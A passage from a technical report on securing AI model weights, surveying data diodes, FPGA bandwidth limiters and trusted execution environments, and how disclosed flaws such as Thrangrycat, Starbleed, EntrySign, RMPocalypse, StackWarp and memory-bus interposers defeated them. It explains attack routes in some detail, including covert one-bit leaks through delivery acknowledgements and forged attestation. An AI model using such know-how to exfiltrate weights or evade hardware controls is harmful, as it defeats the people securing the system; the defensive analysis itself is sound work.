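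If the diode points inward, an intruder who takes over the outer proxy can read, alter or withhold everything on its way in, and send anything to the inner proxy. If the inner proxy has a flaw, they can run code inside the protected network, damage files there and attack other machines. They can keep sending this code new instructions, though they won't see the results. But they can't bring the weights out through the diode, so they need another exit, such as a capped link that carries the model's replies or the drives that carry bulk transfers between sites.

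Digital signatures would let the inner network reject altered incoming files, provided the signing key isn't on the outer proxy. In Dahlstrom and Taylor's example, the sending computer signs the files, so an intruder on that computer could also sign malicious ones.

Public vulnerability databases list at least four flaws in products sold as data diodes, and all four were in software. CISA's *Fox DataDiode Proxy Server CSRF Vulnerability* (2014), a US government advisory, concerns the web page for administering a Fox proxy. An attacker who tricked an administrator into opening a malicious file could take control of the proxy on the attacker's side and interrupt the flow of data. The diode would still carry data only in its original direction.

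Ianis Bernard of NATO found two more flaws in a 2022 audit of the Fox software. One let a malformed packet crash the downstream side, and the other let an attacker write files outside the intended folder. NCC Group's *Software Vulnerability Report* (2023) describes the second flaw only as access to files, limits it to installations with file transfer switched on, and rules out any leak of data. But NVD's *CVE-2022-47526*, the entry in the US vulnerability database, says a remote attacker could use the flaw to run code on the downstream computer without any user action. INCIBE's *CVE-2022-47526* (2023), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates its severity 9.8 out of 10.

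These accounts are compatible because the computer downstream of an inward diode is inside the protected network, so an attacker could get in and still be unable to send anything back through the diode. The vendor fixed both flaws in version 3.4.4, an ordinary software update. INCIBE lists the affected product as Fox DataDiode "firmware", although the certified diode has no firmware. Someone who searches by product name could easily mistake a flaw in the proxy for a flaw in the link.

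The fourth flaw was in DataDiodeX, from another vendor, DataFlowX. It too involved file paths, and INCIBE's *CVE-2024-6445* (2024) rates it 7.5. The title of the official record, MITRE's *Authenticated Local File Inclusion (LFI) in DataFlowX's DataDiodeX* (2024), indicates that the attacker first had to log in. The flaw affects versions from 3.0.0 up to but not including 3.1.7.

Four flaws are too few to compare vendors or designs. The databases mainly record defects in software that many customers run, so they do not list a stray cable or a badly chosen power socket at one site. Probably few outside researchers have ever taken a diode apart. The absence of published flaws in optical links fits their simple design, but for FPGA diodes it may only mean that nobody has looked for flaws.

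### Diodes made of logic

Dahlstrom and Taylor's own diode, which Dahlstrom's company sells, uses an FPGA. The circuit board has paths in both directions, and both run through the chip. On the permitted path, the chip's logic reads each packet's header and passes only packets of one type. It drops every packet on the other path. The developers call the device all-hardware, and no software runs in it, but its direction depends on the bitstream that configures the FPGA.

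They explain that each block of logic can pass everything or nothing. A third network port lets the owner load new blocks into the chip. An attacker who reached that port, and got past any checks on what it accepts, might let data flow through the diode in both directions. Owl Cyber Defense's *Hardware-Based Filtering* describes a more cautious arrangement, in which only a separate administrative processor can load a configuration and the FPGA accepts only signed files. The owner must then also trust the signing key and the circuitry that checks the signature.

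An FPGA can check each message against a strict description of the permitted format and drop any that do not match, including packets that would crash the proxy behind a plain optical diode. Dahlstrom and Taylor's checker for JSON, a common text format for data, needs about 45 clock cycles per byte. At 125 MHz, that limits it to roughly 2.8 MB/s on a link that could carry 125 MB/s. It checks only the form of a message, so a well-formed but harmful instruction still gets through unless someone adds further checks by hand.

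An owner can have both benefits by placing such a filter beside an optical diode. If the filter fails, bad data may get in, but the weights still can't get out through the diode.

CetraC's *Beyond the Firewall* (2026) advertises an FPGA diode that handles TCP/IP in its own circuit and needs no proxies. The company argues, reasonably, that proxies bring software risk back to a boundary that hardware was supposed to enforce. But TCP still requires acknowledgments, so the circuit has to produce them. This moves the proxy's work into the component that enforces one-way flow, where a mistake could matter more. CetraC also claims that nobody can remotely change a hardware diode's policy, because it is fixed in the silicon or the bitstream. For a bitstream, this is true only if nobody can load another one remotely.

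A diode can also be a computer running a microkernel, a small operating-system core that keeps programs apart and controls which of them may exchange messages. A separate program handles each network, and the kernel passes messages between them in only one direction. In the weakest design, ordinary firmware connects to both networks and is just programmed not to forward data the wrong way.

| What blocks the return path | What the owner must trust | What could open it |
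|---|---|---|
| A missing optical or electrical connection | The parts, the wiring, the power supply and delivery | Rewiring, a second cable, control of the power |
| FPGA logic | The bitstream, the tools that produced it and whatever can load another | A design error or a different bitstream |
| A microkernel | The kernel, its settings, the processor and the code that starts it | A flaw in the isolation or a changed setting |
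| Ordinary firmware | The whole program, its network drivers and its update process | A memory error, a changed setting or a malicious update |

### Acknowledgements and second links

Users dislike not knowing whether a file arrived, so Dahlstrom and Taylor offer a feature called Turnstile that confirms delivery. The receiving computer sends an acknowledgement when a transfer is complete. The FPGA intercepts it, and separate circuitry in the FPGA generates a new message to the sender. They say that no information passes from the diode's output to its input.

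This claim is too strong. An acknowledgement is useful only if it depends on what happened at the receiving end, so it must carry information from there. On an inward diode, malicious code inside could acknowledge one transfer and ignore the next, sending out one bit each time. At one bit a second, sending 1 TB of weights would take about 250,000 years, but sending a 256-bit encryption key would take just over four minutes. A thief who already had an encrypted copy of the weights, perhaps from a stolen drive, could then decrypt it. The same arithmetic applies to an intruder who can switch a diode's power on and off.

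Turnstile also has a logic circuit where an optical diode has a gap. If the circuit works as intended, little can leak, but an error that made it forward part of the incoming message instead of generating a new one could leak data far faster.

Some users need full two-way traffic. CetraC gives the example of a lift whose operator wants to monitor it remotely without letting anyone control it that way. The lift's alarm button also needs a two-way voice line. CetraC's product for such cases carries data both ways and isolates each direction in logic. The company has put one online for invited testers to attack, but published no results with the offer.

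A company that serves an AI model has a similar problem, because prompts must come in and replies must go out. Using two optical diodes, one for each direction, would create a two-way connection, so an intruder could send commands through one and receive the weights through the other. This arrangement would also violate a condition of the Fox security target, which requires all links between the two networks to run in the same direction.

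The weights would then be only as safe as the limiter on the outgoing link. The diode on the incoming link would still help, because an ordinary link for prompts would also send confirmations out, and an intruder could hide data in them. With the diode, all network traffic leaving the system would have to pass through the limiter.

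## Cisco's trust anchor and the protection of FPGA configurations

Most FPGAs lose their circuit when the power goes off, so a limiter or diode built on one has to reload its bitstream at every start, usually from an ordinary memory chip beside it on the board. Anyone who can rewrite that memory can replace the circuit, as happened with the FPGA that Cisco used to protect its routers. Encrypting the bitstream is meant to prevent this, but the encryption in a very common family of FPGAs has a flaw that nobody could repair.

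### How Cisco's trust anchor worked

Cisco introduced its Trust Anchor module in 2013 to stop its network equipment from starting altered software. In *Defeating Cisco Trust Anchor*, Kataria, Housley and colleagues examined the version in the ASR 1001-X, a router for large companies. That version is a Xilinx Spartan-6 FPGA that sits next to the Intel processor that runs the router.

At power-on, the FPGA loads its bitstream from a flash memory chip. The bitstream also contains the first code that the Intel processor runs. The FPGA checks this code and the bootloader that runs next, and the bootloader then checks the operating system. If the bootloader fails its check, the FPGA resets the processor after about 100 seconds.

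Nothing checked the FPGA's own bitstream. The router's Linux system included a utility for updating it, and neither the utility nor its underlying driver required a signature. Anyone with full control of Linux could therefore replace the circuit meant to detect altered software.

Changing a circuit usefully is hard when the chip's maker keeps the bitstream format secret, so the researchers, who worked for the security company Red Balloon, targeted the FPGA's pins instead of reconstructing its logic. A Spartan-6 has tens of thousands of logic cells but only 150 to 550 pins, and the FPGA could stop the processor only by sending a signal through a pin. The researchers disabled that signal by changing 15 bytes of the bitstream. The FPGA could still detect an altered bootloader, but it could no longer stop the processor. They also had to correct the bitstream's checksum, which anyone can compute,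 so it catches accidental damage but not tampering.

Their edit also blocked later updates to the bitstream memory, so an owner who installed the official fix after a break-in might not remove the intruder. Red Balloon Security's *Thrangrycat* (2019) gives this lockout as much prominence as the bypass. The company named the flaw, CVE-2019-1649, with three cat emojis, pronounced "Thrangrycat".

The 100-second delay was a separate weakness, because altered code could run for that long even on an intact router. A limiter with the same grace period on a 100 Gbit/s link would let out 1.25 TB before it acted.

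### Access, scope and repair

According to Cisco (2019), an attacker needs administrator privileges, access to the underlying operating system and an exploit written for that hardware platform. The first two requirements offer limited reassurance, because secure boot is meant to stop an intruder who already has that access.

Red Balloon also found a way to get that access remotely. A flaw in the router's web management page let a logged-in user run commands with full privileges. The researcher who discovered it, writing as jamchamb, explains that a second flaw let an attacker send those commands through an administrator's logged-in browser, a technique called cross-site request forgery. Red Balloon disclosed the second flaw later, so the attack at first seemed to require stolen credentials.

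Cisco's advisory lists more than 100 models of router, switch, firewall and plug-in module. SC Media's *‘Thrangrycat’ flaw in millions of Cisco devices could enable ‘Secure Boot’ bypass* puts the number of devices in the millions. The published demonstration covers only the ASR 1001-X, and Cisco considers an exploit for one platform unlikely to work on another. Kataria and colleagues argue that their method applies to every Trust Anchor built on a Spartan-6, because they have to map the pins only once per FPGA family. Both claims can be true, because an attacker can reuse the method but must adapt the configuration file for each platform. Two different models from Cisco's list placed in series would therefore still share the flaw.

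There was no workaround. Cisco released updates over several months from May 2019, with some not due until January 2020. For most models, the update reprograms a low-level hardware component on site, and if this fails the device may need replacing. When Cisco last revised the advisory in November 2019, it knew of no malicious use.

Cisco attributes the flaw to an improper check in the code that manages updates. Kataria and colleagues attribute it to the design, because Cisco built a root of trust, which should be unchangeable, from a reprogrammable chip. According to Tenable's *Thrangrycat*, Cisco publicly disputed that the flaw affects the Trust Anchor. That dispute matters little to a device's owner, because Cisco acknowledges in its advisory that an attacker could tamper with secure boot and start malicious software.

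The dispute over the cause matters more, because it bears on whether the software fix is enough. It is enough if only the update code was wrong. But the update does not give the FPGA a way to verify its bitstream, so another flaw in the software that guards the memory could let an attacker alter it again. Kataria and colleagues conclude that a proper fix needs new hardware, while such routers may stay in service for 10 to 20 years. Red Balloon's account is more convincing. Without the module, the router's security depended on an intruder in Linux being unable to alter the boot software. Adding the module moved that weakness to the bitstream on another chip, which the same intruder could still reach.

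### Encrypted bitstreams and Starbleed

An FPGA can instead check the bitstream itself, and the major makers have offered encryption for this since about 2000. In Xilinx's 7-Series chips, the owner stores a secret key in one-time fuses or battery-backed memory, and the design software encrypts the bitstream with it. The file also carries an authentication tag, a short value computed from the contents and a second secret key. The chip recomputes the tag and starts the circuit only if the two match. An intruder who can write to the flash memory should then be unable to produce a file the chip accepts.

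Ender, Moradi and Paar's 2020 paper *The Unpatchable Silicon* describes Starbleed, an attack that defeats both the encryption and the tag. The attack uses the chip itself to decrypt the file, so it doesn't need to extract the key.

It relies on a familiar property of the encryption mode, cipher block chaining. If *C*ᵢ is the *i*th encrypted block and D is decryption with the secret key, the decrypted block is

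*P*ᵢ = D(*C*ᵢ) ⊕ *C*ᵢ₋₁

where ⊕ compares two blocks bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Flipping a bit in one encrypted block therefore flips the same bit in the next decrypted block. Someone who can guess what a passage contains can change it in a controlled way without knowing the key.

The tag is meant to catch such changes, but it comes at the end of the file. A bitstream contains commands to the chip as well as a description of the circuit, and the 7-Series chips carried out those commands before checking the tag. Ender and colleagues altered one command so that the chip copied 32 bits of decrypted data into a register that outsiders can read. The chip then detected the wrong tag and reset itself, but the reset did not clear that register. They recovered the entire bitstream of one mid-sized chip in 3 hours and 42 minutes by repeating this for each 32-bit piece.

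Xilinx had also put the secret key for the tag inside the encrypted part of the file, so the researchers had that key once they could decrypt the file. They could also use the chip to encrypt data they chose, and so produce a bitstream that the chip would accept as genuine.

The researchers reported the flaw to Xilinx on 24 September 2019. Xilinx confirmed it the next day and said that no patch was possible without changing the silicon. The decryption engine is fixed circuitry and, unlike the chip's programmable logic, cannot be reconfigured. The 7-Series brought in about 35% of Xilinx's revenue at the time. The older Virtex-6 chips are also vulnerable, though on them the attack recovers only 30 of every 32 bits.

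An attacker needs the encrypted file and access to one of two configuration interfaces. JTAG is a standard port for testing and debugging chips. SelectMAP lets another chip, often a microcontroller, supply the bitstream. If that microcontroller is on a network, an intruder who takes it over may not need physical access to the board. CASA, a security research cluster in Bochum, quotes Christof Paar as warning of remote attacks for this reason, but the paper describes them only as possible, depending on the product.

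National Instruments' *Starbleed* reports that the company's products contain Xilinx FPGAs but are unaffected because they do not use bitstream encryption. Being unaffected does not prove that the bitstreams are safe, since they may be protected in some other way or not at all.

Proving that the chip matched its specification would not have revealed the flaw, because the flaw was already visible in Xilinx's published documentation. Ender and colleagues suggest information flow analysis, which traces whether secret data can ever reach a readable output.

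### What later chips changed

The same researchers could not make the attack work on Xilinx's newer UltraScale and UltraScale+ chips. These use a different encryption mode and appear to check each small block of data as it arrives, though the researchers inferred this from experiments and found no official confirmation. All About Circuits quoted Moradi as calling it "highly unlikely" that the latest series had the same vulnerability. But Xilinx had not published the details of the new format, so the failed attempt was only weak evidence that the new chips were secure.

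The newer chips can also verify an RSA signature, which suits a limiter better than a secret-key tag does. To check a tag, a chip must hold the secret that creates tags, but it needs only a public key to check a signature, so an attacker who takes the chip apart still can't sign a new bitstream.

*JustSTART* (Ender, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) showed that the RSA check in the UltraScale and UltraScale+ chips could also be bypassed, and again no patch could remove the flaw. The paper used fuzzing, which feeds a system automatically varied inputs and watches for odd behaviour. The fuzzing also rediscovered Starbleed, and some inputs crashed the FPGA so badly that it stopped responding.

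AMD, which bought Xilinx in 2022, confirmed the bypass. Its *Design Advisory for UltraScale/UltraScale+ FPGA Series* (2024) states that an attacker can load any bitstream without an authentication error if the device checks signatures but does not enforce encryption. Owners can avoid the flaw without replacing the chip by setting a one-time fuse that forces it to use encryption.

In *Design Advisory for Versal ACAP, Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC/RFSoC and UltraScale/UltraScale+ FPGA Devices*, AMD warns that if the owner leaves authentication features unprogrammed, an attacker can take them over, then start their own code or lock the owner out.

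### Findings from 2026 and flaws in loader firmware

AMD's notice *Optical Probing of Readback CRC Bus* (February 2026) reports that researchers could recover decrypted configuration data from 7-Series chips by observing the silicon optically. AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port (ICAP)* (September 2026) describes a similar attack on an internal port through which a running circuit can load further parts of the configuration.

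The September finding weakens one of the remedies that the Starbleed paper discusses. In that scheme, the chip first loads a small signed bitstream containing a decryption engine, which the owner can update if somebody finds a flaw. The engine then decrypts the main circuit and loads it through the internal port, where optical probing can read the decrypted data. The researcher demonstrated this on an Artix-7. AMD believes that other 7-Series chips are also vulnerable in principle, as is the Zynq-7000, on which engineers had built the updatable scheme.

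Other physical attacks expose similar data. AMD's *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs* describes an attack that lowers the chip's supply voltage. AMD believes the attack affects the Kintex-7 and Artix-7 and is investigating later families. Some large FPGAs consist of several pieces of silicon in one package, and someone who takes the package apart can read the unencrypted configuration on the connections between the pieces, according to AMD's *Design Advisory for 7 Series, UltraScale/UltraScale+ Stacked Silicon Interconnect (SSIT) Devices*.

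AMD considers the optical attacks outside what the 7-Series was built to resist, since they need laboratory equipment and direct access to the back of the silicon. That is reasonable for a limiter in a guarded building. The limiter's circuit doesn't have to be secret, and publishing it would help reviewers. But an attacker may steal or buy one unit and study it elsewhere. If every unit holds the same secret key, studying one may help the attacker forge a bitstream for the rest.

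Attackers can exploit firmware flaws without laboratory equipment. Versal, a newer AMD family, combines programmable logic with processors, and its loader firmware accepts requests from those processors to load or read back an FPGA configuration. AMD's *Versal™ Adaptive SoC* explains that the firmware did not check whether the requesting processor was allowed to use the memory named in the request. For a comparable flaw in another family, AMD's *Zynq™ UltraScale+™ SoC Overwriting Protected Memory Regions Through PMU Firmware* recommends that owners using development tools older than version 2025.2 switch off certain services, including bitstream readback.

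This is the same kind of missing permission check as in Caliptra's firmware. An owner can repair it, unlike Starbleed, but access to the circuit now depends on more software. Fixed circuitry has a long life by comparison. AMD plans to sell its Kintex UltraScale+ Gen 2 chips until at least 2045 (NCNOnline, 2026). Unless AMD revised the chip, a flaw found in its silicon in 2030 could still appear in new devices 15 years later.

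### What an FPGA limiter or filter would need

Four protections follow from these cases, and they would not have worked equally well against both failures.

| Measure | Thrangrycat | Starbleed |
|---|---|---|
| The chip verifies the bitstream before acting on any of it | Would have stopped it | Would have stopped it; the 7-Series verified too late |
| Nothing on the protected network can write to the bitstream memory or reach a configuration port | Would have stopped the attack through Linux | Would have stopped a remote attack, but not someone at the board |
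| No debug access | No effect, because the attack used the normal update route | Would have stopped an attack through JTAG, but not through SelectMAP |
| An independent check that the loaded circuit is the reviewed one | Could have detected it | Could have detected a forged bitstream, but not the leak |

Removing the write path is probably the cheapest of these. An intruder who has taken over the servers controls everything on the protected side, so the limiter's bitstream memory should have no connection to the servers, even through a microcontroller. It could be programmed through a connector inside a locked case. A technician would then have to visit every site to install an update, which is tolerable for a circuit that rarely changes but a nuisance for a filter whose message formats change every month.

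Kataria and colleagues also advise against using an FPGA pin to control the processor's reset. In Cisco's design, the FPGA sat beside the processor and had to send a signal to stop it, so disabling that signal let the processor keep running. A limiter should have the traffic running through it, so that an edit like Red Balloon's, which disables an output pin, would cause an outage instead of a leak. But someone who can load any bitstream could replace the existing one with a circuit that copies its input to its output, which is easy to design. The limiter's bitstream therefore needs authentication as well.

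Checking signatures is not enough if the chip accepts old versions, because an intruder could reinstall a validly signed bitstream from before the owner fixed a counter bug. Neither Thrangrycat nor Starbleed relied on reinstalling an old version, but a limiter that can be updated needs a way to reject earlier releases.

Closing the debug port prevents engineers from using it to inspect the circuit. On the 7-Series, turning on encryption also blocks everyone, including the owner, from reading the loaded configuration through the external ports. A limiter would be easier to check if it used signatures without encryption, but AMD's answer to JustSTART is to enforce encryption. AMD adds that the key needs no special handling if the bitstream doesn't have to be secret. In that case, the owner can give reviewers the key so they can decrypt and examine the stored file.

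Checking that the chip has the reviewed circuit takes two comparisons. To confirm that the bitstream came from the reviewed source code, two people can build it on separate machines with the same tools and compare the files. If one machine is compromised, the files should differ. Such a compromise is realistic, as SecurityWeek (2026) reported that AMD had patched two privilege-escalation flaws in Vivado, its software for generating bitstreams. The comparison won't reveal a backdoor in Vivado itself, because both machines would produce the same bad file.

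The owner must then confirm that the device holds this bitstream. Kataria and colleagues recommend checking continuously while the device runs, which Cisco's router did not do for its FPGA. Something other than the circuit being tested must take the measurement. The altered router could still print boot errors, but an attacker could suppress them by changing the bootloader. A separate reader attached to the flash memory does not depend on those messages, but it shows only what the FPGA will load at its next start. An intruder could have changed the running circuit since the last start.

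All of these measures also assume that the FPGA's configuration ports have no undocumented functions. Researchers cast doubt on that assumption in 2012, when they reported a possible backdoor in the ProASIC3, an FPGA from another maker.

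## Attestation undermined by flaws in processors

Limiters and diodes control what leaves a building, but they can't stop an intruder from reading the weights on the server where the model runs, because a running model needs its weights in memory in usable form. A trusted execution environment is a processor feature that addresses this problem by isolating a program and its memory from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. It can also sign a statement about the code it protects. But it depends on far more circuitry and firmware than a limiter does, and in 2025 and 2026 researchers published several ways to defeat it.

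### How a server proves its state

Whoever runs a server can normally read everything on it. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) explains that a trusted execution environment separates whoever runs the chip, such as a cloud provider, from the vendor that secures it and the customer who controls the data. An AI developer could rent servers without letting the provider's staff read its weights, though it would still have to trust the chip's vendor.

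On servers, the feature usually protects a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares hardware with others. A program called the hypervisor manages these machines and can ordinarily read their memory. AMD's version of the feature, SEV-SNP, and Intel's, TDX, encrypt a confidential virtual machine's memory and are supposed to keep the hypervisor from reading or altering it. Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026), in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration*, note that TDX doesn't guarantee that the virtual machine will keep running, since the host can always deny it resources.

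*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes attestation on AMD's chips. The virtual machine requests a report from the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip. The report contains a measurement of the virtual machine's initial memory, its configuration, and the versions of the chip's firmware and microcode. The Secure Processor signs the report with a key unique to that chip. Before releasing the decryption key, the owner of the weights checks the signature against certificates that lead back to AMD's root key.

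In AMD's earlier products the signing key never changed. An attacker could install old firmware with a known flaw, extract the key and sign reports claiming any version. SEV-SNP therefore gives each firmware version a different key. In simplified form, the chip holds a secret root seed, and firmware with version number *v* gets a key derived from

*s*ᵥ = the root seed after 255 − *v* rounds of hashing

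Nobody can run a hash backwards, so an attacker who takes over version 3 can't compute the key for version 4. This protection depends on keeping the root seed secret, because anyone who has it can derive the keys for all versions.

### Joining the GPU's statement to the processor's

A large model's weights are mostly in the memory of GPUs, the chips that do its arithmetic. Nvidia's GPUs sign their own attestation statements, so the owner has to check the GPU's statement as well as the processor's report, and establish that both describe the same machine. Software in the confidential virtual machine typically links the two by checking the GPU's statement before sending the GPU any data. The owner relies on that software because the processor's report includes its measurement. If the report is forged, the GPU may be in a different machine from the one the report describes.

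In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used forged processor reports to present a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, so they did not have to break the GPU's signature. Their programs, including a chat interface for a language model, passed the checks while running with no protection.

Thiergart and colleagues report in the SL5 draft that Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs rely on the processor's trusted execution environment for memory isolation and code verification, so the GPUs do not control these protections themselves. They add that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. They call for accelerators that can deny the host access to their memory without the host's cooperation, authenticate each other directly and resist physical tampering.

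Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, doesn't require trusting the processor, but Thiergart and colleagues warn that such hardware features take years to develop. Another approach they consider promising is to run only combined GPU programs that reviewers have verified cannot leak data. This doesn't need the vendor's help, but it may be harder to engineer. Until one of these approaches is in place, a flaw in the processor can expose weights held on the GPU.

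### EntrySign and the wrong hash function

Processors accept microcode updates only if the manufacturer has signed them. Manufacturers usually sign a file's hash instead of the whole file, which is safe only if nobody can construct a second file with the same hash. In 2025, Google researchers disclosed that AMD's Zen processors used AES-CMAC, an unsuitable function, instead of a secure hash. They named the flaw EntrySign.

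CMAC computes an authentication tag with a secret key, much as Xilinx's bitstream protection does. Someone who knows the key can construct different files with the same tag. Every processor holds the key, so extracting it from one chip would have been enough to do this. The researchers didn't need to extract it because, according to TechSpot, AMD had used an example key from public NIST documentation since the first Zen generation. They could therefore write their own microcode and have the processor accept it as AMD's.

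In their demonstration, Google researchers changed the instruction that supplies random numbers so that it always returned 4. They also made the instruction mark its result as invalid so that correctly written software would reject it, according to the advisory relayed by Openwall (2025), a security project. An attacker could leave out that mark and weaken the encryption keys that programs generate from these numbers.

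The attack needs administrator privileges but no special equipment or physical access. SecurityWeek's *AMD Patches CPU Vulnerability That Could Break Confidential Computing Protections* gives it a severity of 7.2 out of 10. Malicious microcode adds little on an ordinary server, where an administrator can already read everything, but it matters much more for a confidential virtual machine, which is supposed to be safe from the administrator. The trusted execution environment made the security of the weights depend on the processor being free of this flaw, though it didn't create the flaw.

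Google reported EntrySign on 25 September 2024, and AMD fixed it on 17 December, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches a critical microcode vulnerability affecting Zen 1 to Zen 4* (2025). The companies disclosed it in February 2025. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) lists Zen 5 as affected too and says that operating-system updates alone can't fully fix the flaw. A complete fix requires a new BIOS, the firmware that starts the server, from the server's manufacturer.

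A customer renting a server can't install BIOS updates. But Ubuntu's *CVE-2024-56161* describes a separate firmware update that supports attestation on updated systems, so the customer can refuse to send secrets to a host that lacks the fix. Versioned keys help with this if the customer sets a minimum version.

### RMPocalypse and gaps during start-up

SEV-SNP records who owns each page of memory in the Reverse Map Table, which the processor uses to stop the hypervisor from tampering with a confidential virtual machine. The table is itself stored in memory, and Schlüter and Shinde (2025) point out in *RMPocalypse* that its own entries protect it. Those entries can't protect the table while the chip is still setting it up.

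AMD assigned the table's set-up to the Secure Processor, but Schlüter and Shinde of ETH Zurich found that the main processor cores could control parts of its initial contents. A malicious hypervisor could then switch on a debug mode, forge attestation, return a virtual machine to an earlier state or inject code, according to HackMag's *RMPocalypse Vulnerability Compromises AMD SEV-SNP Security*. The flaw affects Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors with SEV-SNP. Exploiting it requires control of the host but no added hardware. AMD fixed it with updates that also raise the version number in attestation reports.

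Two similar flaws followed. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-29939* (2026) describes another way for a privileged attacker to write to the table during initialisation. In April 2026, ETH Zurich researchers disclosed Fabricked, an attack in which a malicious host misconfigures the chip's internal data routes during start-up so that it can read protected memory and forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware reports that the researchers confirmed the attack on Zen 5, while AMD issued firmware for Zen 3 and Zen 4 as well.

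Three flaws published within about six months, all in the same stage, suggest that AMD's start-up process needed a broader review, not just a fix for each reported error. A limiter also needs a separate rule for restarts, but its designer has only one counter to reset, whereas a server processor has to set up several processors, memory and the connections between them before its protections are complete.

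### StackWarp and a hidden setting

The StackWarp attack, which researchers at the German institute CISPA disclosed in January 2026, works after start-up. A program uses an area of memory called the stack to store temporary values and the place to continue from after finishing a task. The processor tracks the current position in the stack with a stack pointer. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* explains that the hypervisor could change an undocumented configuration bit to corrupt this pointer inside a protected virtual machine running on the same core.

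The attacker never sees the decrypted memory but can make the protected program malfunction in exploitable ways. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the researchers recovered a 2048-bit RSA private key from a single faulty signature and bypassed password checks. They also ran code in the virtual machine's kernel. Memory encryption did not prevent these attacks because the hypervisor interfered with the processor's own state.

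CISPA lists Zen 1 to Zen 5 as affected. AMD released microcode fixes for its server chips in July and October 2025, before the disclosure, and scheduled fixes for some embedded models for April 2026.

AMD rated StackWarp as low severity, SecurityWeek reports. It gave RMPocalypse 5.9 out of 10, although the researchers reported a 100% success rate in extracting secrets, according to The Hacker News (2025). The usual scoring system lowers a flaw's rating when the attacker needs administrator privileges, which makes sense for most software but not for confidential virtual machines, because they are designed to withstand a hostile administrator. A moderate score is therefore not a good reason for someone protecting weights to postpone these updates.

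### The 2026 review of Intel's TDX

Intel invited outside reviewers to examine TDX, and their reviews give a better picture of its firmware than isolated discoveries do. Google Project Zero (2023) reported ten confirmed vulnerabilities in version 1.0 before its release. Microsoft then examined 29 possible lines of attack on version 1.5 and confirmed six vulnerabilities, three of which broke the core guarantee of confidentiality and integrity, according to Intel. Google reviewed version 1.5 in 2025, and Swidowski and colleagues published the results in February 2026.

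They found five more vulnerabilities. Four could leak the TDX firmware's own memory and had scores between 4.1 and 4.4. The fifth, with a score of 7.9, let a hostile host take over a virtual machine completely. *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* (Valamehr, 2026), Intel's account of the work, counts another 35 weaknesses, bugs and suggested improvements.

The worst flaw was in live migration, which lets a provider move a running virtual machine to another server. A virtual machine that can migrate is not allowed to be in debug mode, which lets the host read its memory. The firmware checked this rule while importing the machine's settings, but another command could change them before the import finished. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that an attacker could do this after attestation, when the virtual machine already held secrets. The attestation report would have been accurate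 when the owner received it.

Support for migration and nested virtual machines added 34,862 lines to the TDX firmware. The whole module contains about 2 MB of source code, far less than the Linux kernel, so TDX does reduce the amount of code that must be trusted. But an AI developer that never moves a running model between servers still has to trust a module that contains migration code. The severe flaw could be exploited only when migration was enabled, and Swidowski and colleagues advised customers to check their attestation reports for this setting until the fix was fully deployed.

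Intel released updates between September and December 2025. It planned to follow the public disclosure in February with a process that lets customers use attestation to check whether a machine has the updates. Google found no evidence that anyone had used the flaws against its customers.

Google also used its Gemini models to look for Spectre flaws, in which a processor guesses what a program will do next and briefly reads memory that a check should have blocked, leaving traces that reveal its contents. The researchers ran queries on 97 of the firmware's functions, which took about five hours and produced some 200 reports, almost half of them duplicates. After three days of sorting, they had 16 plausible flaws. Nine already had protection, two were not exploitable on current hardware, and five were new. The new flaws led to three entries in the public vulnerability database, each with a severity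 score of 4.1.

The models were less useful for memory errors and logic bugs, where checking each plausible report took experts a long time. Gemini 2.5 Pro could not process the full source code at once and sometimes missed a safety check just before the line it reported. Even so, five hours of computing and three days of human work uncovered the three least severe of the review's five vulnerabilities, while conventional analysis tools found little.

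### Reading memory traffic

WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, all published in 2025, use a small circuit board called an interposer, which sits between a memory module and its slot. Everything that passes through it is encrypted, but server processors encrypt predictably. If *K* is the key, *a* the memory address and *P* the data, the encrypted value is

*C* = E(*K*, *a*, *P*)

Writing the same data to the same address gives the same encrypted value until the key changes. An observer who can't decrypt the data can still recognise repeated values and infer secrets from them.

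Intel's earlier version for personal computers avoided this by mixing in a value that changed with every write, but Intel discontinued it partly because of its effect on performance, according to *TEE Anchor* (2026). It also protected only 512 MB of memory. The server version covers up to 1 TB, but Intel gave up some protection to make the feature practical for large servers.

| Attack | Affected systems | What the interposer does | Result |
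|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | 3rd-generation Intel Xeon with DDR4 memory | Records encrypted traffic | Broke SGX, Intel's feature for isolating individual programs |
| Battering RAM | The same Intel generation; AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Makes different addresses lead to the same memory | Exposed protected data |
| TEE.fail | 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon, Xeon 6 and AMD Zen 5, all with DDR5 | Records encrypted traffic | Extracted an Intel attestation key and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |

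Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for less than $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Shen and Qin also describe the Battering RAM device as low-cost. In the TEE.fail experiments, the researchers controlled the machine's operating system as well, so physical access alone was not enough.

The Intel machine the researchers attacked was fully up to date. Its attestation depends on a key held by a small Intel program inside SGX, even when the report describes a TDX virtual machine. With that key, they could sign reports for virtual machines that had no protection or did not exist. On AMD, they extracted signing keys from a common encryption library despite a newer feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, because that feature can't hide it from equipment attached to the memory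 module.

New microcode won't fix this. Intel told the researchers that microcode can't change the encryption engine in current processors. *TEE Anchor* also calls it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a robust hardware fix.

### Whether physical attacks are out of scope

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation because SEV-SNP was not built to resist physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states the same position. Both companies had excluded these attacks before the research appeared. How much the exclusion matters depends on who controls the building where the hardware is kept.

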